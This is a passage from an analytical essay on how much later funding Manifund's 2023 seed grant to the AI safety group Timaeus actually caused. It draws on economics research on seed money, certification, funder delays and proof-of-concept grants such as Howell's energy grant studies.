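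The order of events doesn't show whether Irving raised the $160 million alone, either. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445* mentions the money before the merger in its list of what Resolution did in its first months, which might suggest that he did. But Resolution had named the Timaeus founders in June, before it announced the grant, so Coefficient Giving presumably knew whom it was funding.

The next table shows what the $143,000 is "worth" by Manifund's method with different inputs.

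| Credit to Timaeus | All $160 million | Only $108 million | Only $108 million, with s at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $19.1 million | $12.9 million | $6.6 million |
| 20% | $7.6 million | $5.15 million | $2.6 million |
| 10% | $3.8 million | $2.6 million | $1.3 million |
| 5% | $1.9 million | $1.3 million | $0.7 million |

For the first grant to repay the programme, Timaeus needs about 14% of the credit, assuming the full grant counts and is not diluted. That share could be right, but nobody can show that it is.

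### The growth of Coefficient Giving's budget

Coefficient Giving's yearly commitments grew sixfold between 2024 and 2026, which explains part of the 53x. Dividing 53 by six leaves about nine, which is not corrected for any growth between 2023 and 2024.

Timaeus's share of the budget better shows how it did relative to other groups. By Manifund's figures, it received $3.5 million in 2025, or 1% of what Coefficient Giving committed that year. The $32 million credited to it in 2026 is about 3% of $1 billion, so its share roughly tripled while its funding rose ninefold. If only the $108 million counts, its share roughly doubled. Even a doubling is impressive for a group that struggled to raise $670,000 two years earlier.

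A donor who wants to know how well the regrantors chose should divide by six to correct for the growth in budgets. To estimate how much good the later money will do, the donor should ask whether opportunities grew as fast as budgets. If they did, a dollar in 2026 buys as much as it used to and needs no discount.

Manifund also says that its first grant to Timaeus could be the best AI safety grant of 2023 by this measure, because the Resolution grant is so much larger than most others. If so, 53x is close to the best return anyone in the field got that year, and a poor guide to what a typical seed grant earns.

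### What the first grant caused

Even with these corrections, every version of the calculation gives the 2023 donors full credit for Timaeus's share of the later money, as if none of it would have come without them.

Manifund's own reviewer, Richardson, doubted this. He wrote of the money Timaeus had raised by early 2025: "It's probable that they would've gotten this other funding regardless, but not guaranteed". He called his review "low-confidence hot takes" and wrote it before the $160 million grant. But he was presenting Manifund's grant as one of its best, so he had no obvious reason to play it down. Manifund does not repeat his caveat in its 2026 post.

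The original proposal supports him. When the team applied to Manifund, it had no other funding, but it had already sent similar and somewhat broader requests to Lightspeed Grants and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The regrantors' decision therefore didn't prompt the team to apply for the money that came next. The founders had also been planning Timaeus since June, two months before the grant.

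Tallinn's programmes were also already funding work on the subject. In the same round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund listed a $20,000 Speculation Grant to the organisers of a summit on singular learning theory (the mathematics behind the idea), and Lightspeed Grants awarded $50,900 for separate work on developmental interpretability. The summit grant probably went to some of Timaeus's founders.

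Hoogland gives more weight to the regrantors. He told Richardson that theirs was the first money the team received for research and that it let them start months earlier. Because the grant was public, other funders could see who was backing the work. He is "pretty sure it played a significant role" in securing the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant and others.

He knows better than anyone what his team would have done without the grant. He is less able to say what persuaded a committee he wasn't on, and he had good reason to be generous to a funder he might need again. But his account and Richardson's are compatible. For example, a grant can raise the chance of later funding from 80% to 95% and play a real part in the decision, even though the later funding would probably have come without it.

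The events of 2024 are weaker evidence for Richardson's view. Donors on Manifund gave Timaeus only about an eighth of what it asked for, and the group dropped some of the proposed projects but survived on other funders' money. By then, however, it had a staff of six or seven and several papers, rather than just the plan it had in August 2023.

Hoogland's other claim, about the head start, is easier to accept. Without the regrantors, the team would probably have waited until the autumn, so the grant gave it a few extra months of research. The extra research is a direct effect of the $143,000 and counts as leverage only if it brought later money forward. If it brought Coefficient Giving's 2025 grants forward by two months, and Timaeus spent that $3.5 million over a year, two months of funding are worth about $580,000, or about $4 for every dollar of the first grant.

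The head start probably did little to bring about Resolution sooner. Resolution's founders argue that AI models had only recently become good enough to automate parts of alignment research. Irving's departure from the institute and the growth of Coefficient Giving's budget did not depend on whether Timaeus opened in August or December 2023.

### The case for giving early and fast

Manifund has a good argument that doesn't depend on the 53x. It describes a problem it calls "funder chicken", in which each donor waits for another to pay to save its own money. A commenter on Manifund's post recalled that some grantmakers for the Survival and Flourishing Fund were less willing to support a project if they expected Coefficient Giving to do so. Waiting makes sense for each funder, but it can leave a founder without income for half a year, which a regrantor can prevent by deciding quickly.

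Manifund adds that months matter because AI is advancing quickly. It cites a forecast, *AI 2040*, in which the leading AI company is three months ahead of its rivals when it fully automates its own research. The comparison is loose, since a company's lead over its rivals is not the same as a safety group's starting date, and a group delayed in 2023 may have caught up by the time it matters. The general point is still sound, because research that might take years to pay off does more good if it starts early, particularly if later researchers build on it.

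Timaeus reports that in its first year it found the abrupt changes it was looking for in small models, while larger models developed in stages without such sharp breaks. Richardson thinks the study answered the question of whether the approach deserved more work, though he says he is not well placed to judge the research. Adam Gleave, who leads the safety organisation FAR.AI and disclosed that he informally advised Timaeus, praised how well the team worked. But he had not examined its research in depth and was somewhat sceptical of this kind of theory.

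A donor in August 2023 could reasonably have made the grant for that research alone, without foreseeing the $160 million. The grant was small, the team had relevant experience, and the study would show within six months whether to continue.

### A range for the leverage

The first grant's estimated leverage depends on how much money came after it and on the chance that Timaeus would not have existed without the regrantors. Timaeus had raised about $4.2 million before the merger, mostly from Coefficient Giving, not counting the UK AI Security Institute's grants and some smaller sums. The later money also includes Timaeus's share of the Resolution grant.

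That chance is a guess based on two others. The first is the chance that Tallinn's programmes would have turned Timaeus down because it lacked the Manifund grant, and the second is the chance that the team would then have given up instead of finding money elsewhere. The cautious case below puts these at 10% and 30%, the middle case at 20% and 50%, and the generous case at 40% and 75%. All three fit Richardson's view that the later money would probably have come anyway.

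The last column supposes that the later money would have done 80% as much good elsewhere.

| Case | Chance that Timaeus depended on the grant | Share of Resolution's money | Total later money | Leverage | Gain per dollar granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 3% | 10% of $108 million | $15.0 million | 3 | $0.60 |
| Middle | 10% | 20% of $108 million | $25.8 million | 18 | $3.60 |
| Generous | 30% | 20% of $160 million | $36.2 million | 76 | $15 |

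The two-month head start would add about 4 to the leverage in the cautious case and slightly less in the others. Crediting Timaeus with half of the $160 million would raise the generous figure to about 176. If the Survival and Flourishing Fund would certainly have paid, the only leverage comes from the head start.

In the middle case, the regrantors caused about $2.6 million of later funding, half of what Manifund has regranted since 2023. The grant repays the programme only in the generous case, where they caused about $10.9 million, and even then the gain falls to about $2.2 million after allowing for what the money would have done elsewhere. These figures leave out the research that the $143,000 itself paid for. With that research included, the grant looks good in the middle case and may have been worthwhile in the cautious one.

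The 80% figure could be too high or too low. Resolution's founders already worked on alignment, and Resolution admits that it may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers by recruiting from the same small pool as everyone else. This suggests that much of the good would have happened without it. But if Coefficient Giving would otherwise have held the money for years because it lacked projects of this size to fund, the true figure could be far below 80%. At 40%, all the gains in the table would triple.

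The six people who made recommendations in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2023 round could easily reduce some of the uncertainty. They could say whether they knew about the Manifund grant when they assessed Timaeus, and whether they would have recommended less without it.

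## When a first grant persuades other donors

Jesse Hoogland believes that other funders backed Timaeus partly because they could see who had already funded it. Professional fundraisers count on the same effect. *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving* (List and Lucking-Reiley, 2002) quotes a manual's advice that charities not approach the public until they have pledges for 40% to 50% of their goal.

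Economists have offered two main explanations for why early money attracts other donors. It may bring a project close enough to the sum it needs that other donors stop worrying about wasting their money. Or donors may take it as a sign that someone has looked into the project and thinks well of it, an effect called certification. A small grant rarely covers much of what a project will need, so it is more likely to work through certification.

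### Reaching a minimum

In 1998 the economist James Andreoni published a model of projects that need a minimum sum to exist. Suppose a research group needs $300,000 to open, and each of three donors would give $100,000 if the other two did. The group opens if they all expect the others to give, but if they all expect the others to hold back, nobody gives, because a lone gift would be wasted. A seed grant of $200,000 prevents this, since any one donor can then give the remaining $100,000, but a seed grant of $20,000 doesn't, because a lone donor would still have to find $280,000.

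In this theory, a seed grant has no effect until it reaches a critical size, and then it has a large effect. The theory doesn't apply if one donor would pay for the whole project. Coefficient Giving could cover the full budget of almost any new AI safety group, so the critical size matters mainly for projects that it can't or won't fund. A promise to refund donors if the project doesn't raise enough money should also make seed money unnecessary, because nobody risks wasting a gift. *Seeds to Succeed*, a laboratory test of the theory, supports it for projects with high enough fixed costs.

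### Showing that someone has checked

*The informational value of sequential fundraising* (Vesterlund, 2002) models two donors with the same income and a charity that is equally likely to be valuable or useless. Neither donor knows which at first, but the first donor can pay to find out. The second sees how much the first gave.

If each donor has an income of $100,000, the outcome depends on the price of checking:

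- If checking costs $19,000 or more, nobody checks, and the charity raises about $22,000 whether it is valuable or useless.
- If checking costs less, the first donor can find it worthwhile. A useless charity then raises nothing. A valuable one raises more than the $67,000 or so that it would have raised if both donors had known its quality from the start.

The valuable charity does so well because the first donor, to convince others, has to give more than someone who hadn't checked would be willing to give. Announcing the gift makes no difference if checking is too expensive or if everyone already knows how good the charity is. *Why Announce Leadership Contributions?* (Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund, 2001) tested the idea in a laboratory, and the results fit the theory, according to *Leadership Giving in Charitable Fund-Raising* (Andreoni, 2006).

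Andreoni adds that a donor who finds a charity merely decent would still like others to think it excellent, because they would then give more to something the donor cares about. The others know this, so only an unusually large gift convinces them. They judge a gift by how much the donor gives up, so a $20,000 grant from someone with $50,000 to spend is better evidence than the same grant from a large foundation.

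### Three thousand letters in Florida

In 1999, List and Lucking-Reiley tested seed money on real donors during a University of Central Florida campaign to fund a new centre for environmental policy. They wrote to 3,000 households that earned over $70,000 a year and had given to charity before. They divided the households at random into six groups of 500 and asked each group to help buy a different $3,000 computer. The letters said the centre already had 10%, 33% or 67% of the price. Half the letters also promised a refund if the group didn't raise the rest, while the others said the centre would spend the money on something else in that case.

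| Seed money | Refund promised | Number of gifts | Average gift | Total given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 (10%) | No | 17 | $11.88 | $202 |
| $300 (10%) | Yes | 20 | $18.95 | $379 |
| $1,000 (33%) | No | 33 | $24.39 | $805 |
| $1,000 (33%) | Yes | 31 | $27.84 | $863 |
| $2,000 (67%) | No | 42 | $35.36 | $1,485 |
| $2,000 (67%) | Yes | 40 | $44.38 | $1,775 |

The groups with the most seed money gave 5.6 times as much as those with the least, because more people gave and they gave more each. The refund promise raised total gifts by 21%, almost entirely through larger gifts. But the university had to return the money in two of the three refund groups, so it kept less from those groups than from the others.

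These results only partly fit Andreoni's 1998 model. Giving rose steadily with the seed money instead of jumping at a critical point, and seed money worked about as well with a refund promise as without one. List and Lucking-Reiley think certification may explain the pattern better, but that isn't certain either, because the letters didn't say who provided the seed money. Donors may also have taken the seed money as a hint about how much to give.

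For someone considering a small grant, the results are less encouraging than the sixfold increase suggests. Each seed dollar above the first $300 brought in only about 80 cents from other donors, so the larger seed didn't pay for itself. The smallest seed raised the least, and because the experiment had no group without seed money, it couldn't test whether the first $300 helped at all. List and Lucking-Reiley suggest that it may even have hurt, if people took 10% as a sign that the fundraisers weren't trying hard.

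Many seed grants in AI safety are a small share of what the project later needs. The regrantors' grant to Timaeus was at most about 14% of what the group hoped to raise the following spring, and less than 0.1% of the later grant to Resolution. If a grant that small persuades other donors, it has to be because of who made it and why.

### Whose money comes first

Karlan and List (2020), in *How Can Bill and Melinda Gates Increase Other People's Donations*, tested whether the donor's name matters. TechnoServe, a charity that helps farmers and small businesses in poor countries, wrote to 61,466 people who had never given to it. Every letter offered to add $2 for each $1 donated. Half the letters named the Gates Foundation as the source of the matching money, and the rest called the source anonymous.

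When the letters named the foundation, 1.06% of people gave, up from 0.84%, and the average amount raised per letter went from 31 cents to 44 cents. That is roughly $4,000 more over about 30,000 letters. The effect was about five times as large among people who had given to other poverty charities the foundation supported. Karlan and List argue that these people were more likely to know the foundation's work and trust its judgement.

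Karlan and List also tested this explanation more directly in a national survey. After learning that the Gates Foundation backed TechnoServe, 35% of people rated it as high quality, compared with 27% otherwise. But the difference was no longer statistically significant when they used the full five-point scale. They accept that a famous name may simply attract attention, or that people may like to copy celebrities.

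The donors in *A Glimpse into the World of High Capacity Givers* (Levin, Levitt and List, 2016) knew the recipient well, unlike a household that gets a letter from an unfamiliar charity and has little else to judge it by. They were 5,675 wealthy people on the donor list of the University of Chicago's business school, and 95% of them had an MBA. In autumn 2009 they all received a fundraising letter from Levitt. Some also got a signed copy of his new book, an invitation to hear him or his co-author speak, or both. Others got an offer to match their gifts with $1 or $2 for each $1 they gave by the end of the year. Levin and her colleagues treat all these extras as signals that the campaign was serious.

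Over the next three and a half years, people who received an extra gave about $8,700 more on average than those who got only the letter. The researchers estimate that this brought the university over $30 million. One man's $10 million gift accounts for about half of the effect. When they counted no gift above $1 million, the difference fell to about $2,300 and was no longer statistically significant. Almost none of the extra money arrived while the matching offers were open. The school's own graduates can't have learned much about its quality from a signed book, so the experiment is weak evidence that rich donors respond to certification.

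A first funder can give its money outright or offer to match other donors' gifts. Karlan and List cite an experiment in which a plain seed gift raised more from other donors than a matching offer did. In *Informative fundraising*, Krasteva and Saboury (2018) try to explain such results by supposing that donors also judge a charity's quality by whether it chooses to use a seed gift or a match. Matching offers may also be less conditional than they look. In 2000 the Kresge Foundation, whose grants generally required recipients to raise matching funds, withdrew only 0.62% of the nearly $108 million it had pledged. Andreoni suggests that donors may treat such pledges as outright gifts.

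### Funders who check for themselves

Unlike a household in Florida, Coefficient Giving employs people to assess proposals, so a first grant should sway it only by adding information its staff wouldn't find themselves. Investors also do their own checking, and Sabrina Howell found little sign that grants to energy start-ups worked as certification.

A regrantor who has mentored an applicant, as Evan Hubinger had mentored Hoogland, can know things that are hard to see in a proposal, such as how the applicant takes criticism and whether they finish what they start. Suppose a large funder thinks that one in five applicants of a certain kind will do excellent work, and a regrantor who has mentored them would back 60% of the excellent ones and 15% of the rest. Out of 100 applicants, he would back 12 who are excellent and 12 who aren't, so his grant should raise the funder's estimate of the chance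 that an applicant will do excellent work from 20% to 50%. A less selective regrantor who backed 90% of the excellent ones and 75% of the rest would raise it only to 23%.

The large funder could also phone the mentor who made the first grant and ask about the student. The grant is then useful evidence only if it adds something to his reference. It may, because a mentor who wants a former student to succeed has an obvious reason to exaggerate and gives up nothing by doing so. Spending a large part of a limited budget on the student is more convincing than praise. By that standard, many regrants are weak evidence, because a few thousand dollars is a small sacrifice for someone with $50,000 or more to give away.

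Closeness to an applicant can also make a grant less informative to other funders. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, used $250,000 of his Manifund budget to support a publishing platform at his own organisation. Other funders could have guessed that he believed in the platform, so they learned less from the grant. Richardson liked the project but doubted that it was a good use of regranting. Hendrycks disagreed, partly because the platform was only a couple of weeks old.

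Other funders learn the most from a first grant when they know little about the recipient. Austin Chen of Manifund says that large regrants to established organisations don't signal much because everyone already has a view of those groups.

Public grants can also help by making a project visible. In 2024 Gavin Leech asked for $8,000 to $17,000 to update his survey of AI safety research. Two Manifund regrantors quickly gave him $9,000. An employee of Coefficient Giving saw the proposal in a forum post by Manifund, and the foundation added $5,000. Other donors gave $12,000. Coefficient Giving declined to pay for a more polished version for policymakers, so it was evidently judging the parts of the proposal for itself, and there is no sign that it relied on the regrantors' opinion.

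Certification may matter more for the wealthy AI company employees who are expected to start giving. Many of them will have little time to assess new groups, which makes them more like the second donor in Vesterlund's model. If Karlan and List are right about why the Gates name worked, a regrantor's backing will mainly persuade people who know the regrantor's work.

### Following one early judgement

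In Vesterlund's model, the second donor never checks the charity after the first gift, even if checking is affordable. If the second donor did plan to check, the first could learn that the charity was good, give as little as someone who hadn't checked, and leave the second to discover the truth and pay. The second donor expects this and assumes that the first already knows. Skipping the second check does no harm in the model, where a check always gives the right answer, but real funders make mistakes.

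Suppose that half of all proposals are good and that each funder judges them correctly 70% of the time. If five funders approve a project independently, the chance that it is good is about 99%. If four of them only followed the first, the chance is still 70%, although an outsider would see five approvals in both cases.

Richardson prefers a large regrant to come from several regrantors, as it did for Timaeus, because it shows that several experts think the project is worth funding. This makes sense if the regrantors decided separately. On a public platform, though, later regrantors can see who has already given, and some may be relying on the first one's judgement. A later funder can guard against this by asking each regrantor what they knew before they saw the others' decisions.

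### Rejections and silence

A refusal is evidence against an applicant, just as a grant is evidence in the applicant's favor. The selective regrantor in the earlier example turns down 76 of the 100 applicants, and only eight of those 76 are excellent. A large funder who hears of a refusal should therefore lower its estimate of the chance that the applicant is excellent from 20% to about 11%. Across all 100 applicants, these decreases exactly offset the increases for the applicants he backs. Certification can direct money to better projects, but it can't raise the average estimate for the whole group.

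If news of a refusal reduces rejected applicants' later funding, a regression discontinuity that compares them with the winners overstates what the grants added. Part of the gap is funding that the rejected applicants lost because they applied.

Most refusals in AI safety are private, which limits the damage, but the absence of a grant can have a similar effect. In Andreoni's 2006 model, the richest donor checks a project's quality first, so if that donor gives nothing, everyone else concludes that the quality is low. Vesterlund suggests that a charity would also reveal its low quality by asking anyone other than the wealthiest donor first. By that logic, a founder who goes to a regrantor before Coefficient Giving looks suspicious, although the founder may just need the money quickly.

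Funders treat other donors' choices as evidence of a project's value. When a regrantor gave Epoch AI $200,000 to develop a new benchmark, Richardson noticed that Epoch's large funders weren't paying for that project. He wondered whether they and Epoch's leaders thought it less valuable than the rest of Epoch's work.

Funders can also pass over a project for reasons unrelated to its quality. SaferAI, a French group that works on managing AI risks, can't take Coefficient Giving's money, according to the regrantor who funded it. ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology, was running on $35,000 a year when two regrantors began giving it a total of $37,000. One of them, Joel Becker, explained publicly that philanthropists avoided the subject because they lacked expertise and feared the politics. An explanation like this may help a project as much as the grant does, because it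 gives other funders a reason not to treat the lack of funding as a bad sign.

Even a visible shortfall need not be fatal. Larger funders kept supporting Timaeus after its public appeal in 2024 fell far short.

### Waiting for someone else to pay

Andreoni's 2006 model also describes the stand-off that Manifund calls "funder chicken", in which donors hope to avoid the costs of checking and backing a project. If everyone knows one another's costs, the donor with the most to gain relative to the cost gives at once, because waiting is pointless. If the costs are private, donors wait to see whether someone else will give first. Each donor will wait only so long, and the project gets its first gift when one of them reaches that limit.

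The same reasoning applies when funders have finished checking and only the bill is left. A funder who wants a project to go ahead gains by waiting another month if

chance that someone else pays that month × size of the grant > cost of a month's delay

Suppose either of two funders would make a $60,000 grant. If each thinks there is a 10% chance that the other will pay this month, waiting saves each funder $6,000 on average. If a month's delay loses only $4,000 worth of research, both will wait. But one of them has to pay in the end, so together they save no money and lose the $4,000 worth of research.

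The funders wait only because each values its own money more than the other's. If they agreed completely on what was worth funding, they wouldn't care which of them paid and would have no reason to wait. Waiting can also hurt the founder because outsiders can't tell a funder who is waiting from one who has said no.

A regrantor can end the stand-off by paying the $60,000. The large funders then keep that money, so the grant's value depends on how many months of delay it prevents and what they do with the savings. A smaller grant could prolong the stand-off. If it keeps the founder going for six months, the large funders lose less from each month's delay and can wait until the money has nearly run out.

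Andreoni suggests a fundraiser could shorten the wait by bringing the most likely lead donors together to share the cost of checking. He also thinks an independent foundation could be the first donor. Lightcone Commons, where several funders can share a grant, comes close to his first suggestion.

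## When a first grant pays for proof that an idea works

A large funder that doubts an idea may change its mind when it sees a working test, but the people who could pay for the test often want to see the result first. A small grant can pay for this proof of concept. The best evidence that later funding then follows comes from Small Business Innovation Research, a programme the US Congress set up in 1982 to fund research at small firms.

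### The energy grants

*Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014) studied the Department of Energy's part of the programme. A firm could win a first-phase grant of $150,000 (less in earlier years) for about nine months of early testing. About a year later it could apply for a second-phase grant of $1 million for a larger demonstration. The department took no shares in the firms and didn't monitor how they spent the first grant.

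Each competition covered a narrow subject, such as solar-powered desalination, and drew about ten applicants on average. Three outside experts reviewed each proposal, and officials then ranked the applicants without knowing how many would be funded. A separate office set that number, usually one or two. If it funded two firms, the third-ranked firm got nothing, although it would have won if there had been one more award.

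Chance therefore largely decided which firms near the line won, so Howell could isolate the effect of the grant by comparing firms just above and below it, a method called regression discontinuity. Before they applied, firms on the two sides had raised venture capital and filed patents at similar rates. As a further check, she drew a false line between the two lowest-ranked winners, and the effect disappeared. She had rankings for 863 competitions from 1995 onwards, and left out firms that had already won one of these grants.

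About 10% of the firms just below the line later raised venture capital, compared with 19% of those just above it. The gap is nine percentage points, give or take about five, and more than two-thirds of it appeared within two years. The published version, *Financing Innovation* (Howell 2017), also finds that the chance of raising venture capital roughly doubled. Her findings on some other outcomes are less consistent. In 2014 she found no clear effect on whether firms survived, but a later summary of her work lists survival among the gains.

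The $1 million grants had no measurable effect on later venture capital. The estimates are imprecise, but even at the top of their range, these grants did far less per dollar than the first grants.

This doesn't show that second grants are useless in general, because many of the most promising firms had left before the second round. Of the firms that won a first grant, 37% never applied for another, and they were about twice as likely as those that did to raise venture capital within two years (19% against 8% or 9%). In a later NBER summary, *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell attributes their not applying partly to rules that barred a firm from changing its business strategy or letting investors own more than half of it.

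### Certification, wealth or a prototype

Howell considered three explanations for the effect of the first grant. Investors may have taken the award as a sign that the firm was good, which is called certification. The money may have made the firm richer, however it was spent, so that its founder could accept investment without giving up too much of the company. Or the firm may have used the grant to build a prototype, which showed investors whether the technology worked.

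The rankings provide a test of certification, because investors saw who had won but never saw the ranks. The share of firms that raised venture capital jumped at the line between winners and losers but was roughly flat on each side of it. If the officials could recognise good firms, higher-ranked firms should have raised money more often than lower-ranked ones within each group. A rational investor would therefore have learned almost nothing from an award, and nearly all of the thirty or so investors Howell interviewed told her that they gave awards little weight.

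The test isn't conclusive, and Howell doesn't claim to have ruled out certification. Investors may trust an award even when it carries no information. One of the extra tests in the appendix to *Financing Innovation* also suggests that firms far down the rankings did somewhat worse, so the officials may have been able to spot weak applicants. And a finding about government officials doesn't show what other funders can learn from a regrantor who has worked with the applicant for a year.

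The second-phase grants count against the wealth explanation. If cash alone had brought in the investors, $1 million should have done more than $150,000.

The remaining explanation is that the grant pays for a prototype. Oscilla Power, a Seattle firm that generates electricity from ocean waves, won a first-phase grant in May 2011 to test its generator and mooring lines. Six months later it raised $1.6 million from investors. Its chief executive told Howell that the tests had helped but that the award itself had not served as a certification.

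The size of the grant seems to have mattered too. In 2008 and 2009, a $100,000 grant raised a firm's chance of getting venture capital by about 9 percentage points. In 2010 and 2011, a $150,000 grant raised it by 18. If the grants helped only by signalling a firm's quality to investors, making them 50% larger shouldn't have doubled their effect. But other things also changed in those years, including the amount of government stimulus money in the energy industry.

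Howell's model shows how a prototype can attract investors without making the average firm look any better. An investor who isn't sure what to make of a firm assumes that it is closer to the average than it appears:

expected quality = (1 − w) × average quality + w × how good this firm looks

The weight w is the variance in firms' true quality divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the investor's errors. It approaches 1 as the evidence becomes more reliable.

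Suppose the average firm scores 50, one firm looks like an 80, and an investor backs any firm with an expected score above 60. If the investor gives that impression a weight w of 0.25, the firm's expected score is 57.5 and the investor declines. If a prototype confirms the impression and raises w to 0.5, the expected score rises to 65 and the investor funds the firm. The same change in w would lower the expected score of a firm that looks like a 40 from 47.5 to 45, but the investor would not have backed it in either case. Better evidence brings in more money because it moves some of the strong firms above the threshold, while the weak ones would not have been funded anyway. Certification, by contrast, would raise the expected score of every winner.

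### From 33x to 3x

The energy grants also show how far a success story can mislead. Howell mainly counted how many firms raised venture capital, because investors often don't disclose the amounts. We can convert her result into dollars by using an invented figure of $5 million for each firm that raised any money.

| What a funder might report | Arithmetic | Per dollar of grant |
|---|---|---|
| One winner that raised venture capital | $5 million / $150,000 | 33x |
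| The average winner, failures included | 19% × $5 million / $150,000 | 6.3x |
| What the grant caused | (19% − 10%) × $5 million / $150,000 | 3x |

The first two figures are follow-on ratios and the third is the leverage. A funder that counted every failure would still report a ratio about twice the leverage, because roughly ten of every 19 successful winners would have raised the money anyway. All three figures are proportional to round size, so with rounds of $1 million they would be 6.7x, 1.3x and 0.6x. Given the margin of error in Howell's estimate, the 3x leverage could be anywhere from about 1.4x to 4.6x.

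Even the 3x figure depends on counting the investors' money as new. If they would otherwise have put it into firms that were 80% as good, the gain is 60 cents per dollar of grant, not counting the research the grant paid for. Howell looked for signs that winners took money from the losing applicants. If they did, the grant's effect on venture funding should have been larger when winners and losers came from the same city, because venture capitalists tend to invest close to home. The effect was 12 percentage points in those cases and 10 in the others, a difference that could easily be chance. She couldn't test whether winners took money from firms that had never applied.

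### Where the grants did most

The effect was larger for the firms that probably had the most trouble raising money. It was about 17 percentage points for firms up to two years old and 9 for older ones. In new markets such as solar and wind it was 18 points, compared with 7 in established ones such as coal and gas. A grant raised a solar firm's chance of venture capital from about 11% to 35%. The effect was also about 7 points larger in periods when American venture capitalists made few deals than when they made many. These comparisons are less certain than the main result, because young firms and periods with few deals differ from others in many ways.

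AI safety in 2026 fits only part of this pattern. Its organisations are young and most of its methods are unproven, but money is plentiful by the field's past standards. Judging by the years when funding was scarce, a seed grant should cause less later funding now than the same grant did in 2023, because more projects will find money without it.

However, the grants did more for firms in the San Francisco area and in other cities with a lot of venture capital for their size, which Howell calls a puzzle. Perhaps a prototype is worth most when investors are nearby to see it. If so, a field with rich funders and few proven projects is a good place to pay for proof. Proof may also help large funders that are short of staff time, as Coefficient Giving says it is, because a clear result takes less time to assess than a promising plan.

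### Open and tightly specified calls

A funder that pays for a test can also decide what firms test. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compares two kinds of competition that the US Air Force ran side by side from 2018. In the conventional kind, the Air Force asked for something specific, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. In the open kind, firms could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need. Evaluators scored both kinds in the same way, which let the researchers compare firms that narrowly won with firms that narrowly lost, among 2,283 firms that had never won before.

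An open award of about $50,000 raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital by 12 percentage points. It also made firms more likely to file patents and win ordinary military contracts. A conventional award of $150,000 had no positive effect on any of these. If anything, it helped firms win more grants from the same programme.

Part of the difference in venture capital may come from who applied. Nearly 10% of open applicants had already raised venture capital, compared with about 2% of conventional applicants. Among firms that had earlier applied to a conventional competition, open awards still led to more military contracts and more original patents. The effect on venture capital was positive, but no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for each firm's age, size and technology.

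The open awards probably worked differently from the energy grants. They paid for three months of work and a report, and the researchers think winners could then show investors that a very large customer was interested. An AI safety group could offer similar evidence if an AI company or a government agency agreed to use its tool.

Specific calls can succeed, as the energy competitions did. Those were fairly specific too, though Howell and colleagues consider them more open than the Air Force's conventional ones. The Department of Energy also gave a larger share of its awards to newcomers. In 2019 about half of its winners had won nothing in the previous three years, compared with a quarter at the Department of Defense.

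The defence programme also shows how follow-on ratios can mislead. After Congress renewed the whole federal programme in April 2026, Cohen, Feldman and Stern wrote in Issues in Science and Technology that firms in the defence part attract more than $4 of other defence funding for each dollar they receive from it. That ratio doesn't show how much of the other funding the firms would have won anyway. Firms with the Air Force's conventional awards might have won nearly all of it, since those that narrowly won an award were no more likely to get other defence contracts than those that narrowly lost.

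### Studies that found less

Wallsten (2000), in *The Effects of Government-Industry R&D Programs on Private R&D*, studied the same federal programme with data from the 1980s and reached a much less favourable conclusion. Wallsten found no effect on employment, and found that firms spent about a dollar less of their own money on research for every grant dollar they received. A firm that was going to run a test anyway can let the government pay for it and use its own money for something else.

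Wallsten's and Howell's results can both be right, because Wallsten looked at what publicly traded firms spent on their own research, while Howell looked at outside investment in firms that were mostly small and often new. Howell also concludes, in the NBER summary, that awards crowd out private investment among larger firms that win many of them. A funder could easily miss this crowding out, according to a Cato Institute article, because a government that backs the most promising proposals may create "an illusion of success", with plenty of products and success stories that would have existed without its support.

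Kerr, Lerner and Schoar (2014), in *The Consequences of Entrepreneurial Finance*, studied two groups of angel investors, wealthy people who put their own money into start-ups. The ventures the groups backed later raised more money than the ones they rejected. But the groups' decisions often depended on small differences in how many members were interested, and among ventures close to the deciding level of interest, the gap in later financing disappeared. The groups therefore seem to have picked ventures that would have raised more money anyway. The backed ventures were still more likely to survive and grow, and the researchers suggest that money may not have been the angels' main contribution.

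European studies disagree about the mechanism. Santoleri, Mina and colleagues (2024), in *The causal effects of R&D grants*, also compared firms on either side of a cutoff. Howell and colleagues describe that study as finding a strong effect on investment that came from the money, not from certification. Levratto and Quignon (2021), in *Innovation Performance and the Signal Effect*, found that European proof-of-concept grants helped small firms borrow, and took this as a sign that lenders trusted the award. Their evidence for that interpretation is weaker because they compared winners with firms that had similar recorded characteristics, which leaves more room for selection bias. Lenders may also have been responding to what the firms did with the money.

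### What counts as proof in AI safety

A small grant to an AI safety project can usually buy evidence about only one step of the argument that the project will help prevent harm. That harm may be years away, and a method that works on today's models may fail on more capable ones. An energy firm's investors can check whether a generator produces electricity, and customers later decide whether it is worth buying, but AI safety research has no such market.

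The $190,000 that two students received through Manifund paid for evidence of this limited kind. It funded the WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) benchmark, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Its makers used it to study unlearning, the removal of dangerous knowledge from a model while leaving its other abilities intact. A funder who sees only a plan for such a benchmark is left wondering whether experts can write questions that track dangerous knowledge without publishing the most dangerous parts. Once the questions exist, other researchers can read them, run them on their own models and judge for themselves.

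The benchmark proves much less about safety. A model that answers the questions correctly may not be able to help someone make a weapon, because that takes practical skill as well as facts. A low score after unlearning doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone, since further training might restore it. The funded work showed that the measurement was feasible, but not how much using it could reduce the danger.

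Such a grant can be worthwhile even if it attracts no follow-on funding, and so has a leverage of zero, because developers can use a public benchmark without paying the people who made it. Anyone who credits the grant with later funding for unlearning research would have to show that the funders relied on this benchmark and that nobody else would soon have built a similar one.

Some research allows a stricter test. If a group claims it can detect deceptive models, an outsider can train a few models to deceive, mix them with ordinary ones and ask the group to identify them. Theoretical work is harder to judge, and two outsiders took different views of Timaeus's approach after its first study. Almost any result can look like progress if nobody has agreed beforehand what would count as failure.

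### From investors to donors

Howell treats venture capital as an early sign that a firm will succeed, because investors lose their own money when they misjudge a prototype. A donor who misjudges a research result may never find out, so follow-on funding from donors is weaker evidence that an idea works, even when a seed grant caused that funding.

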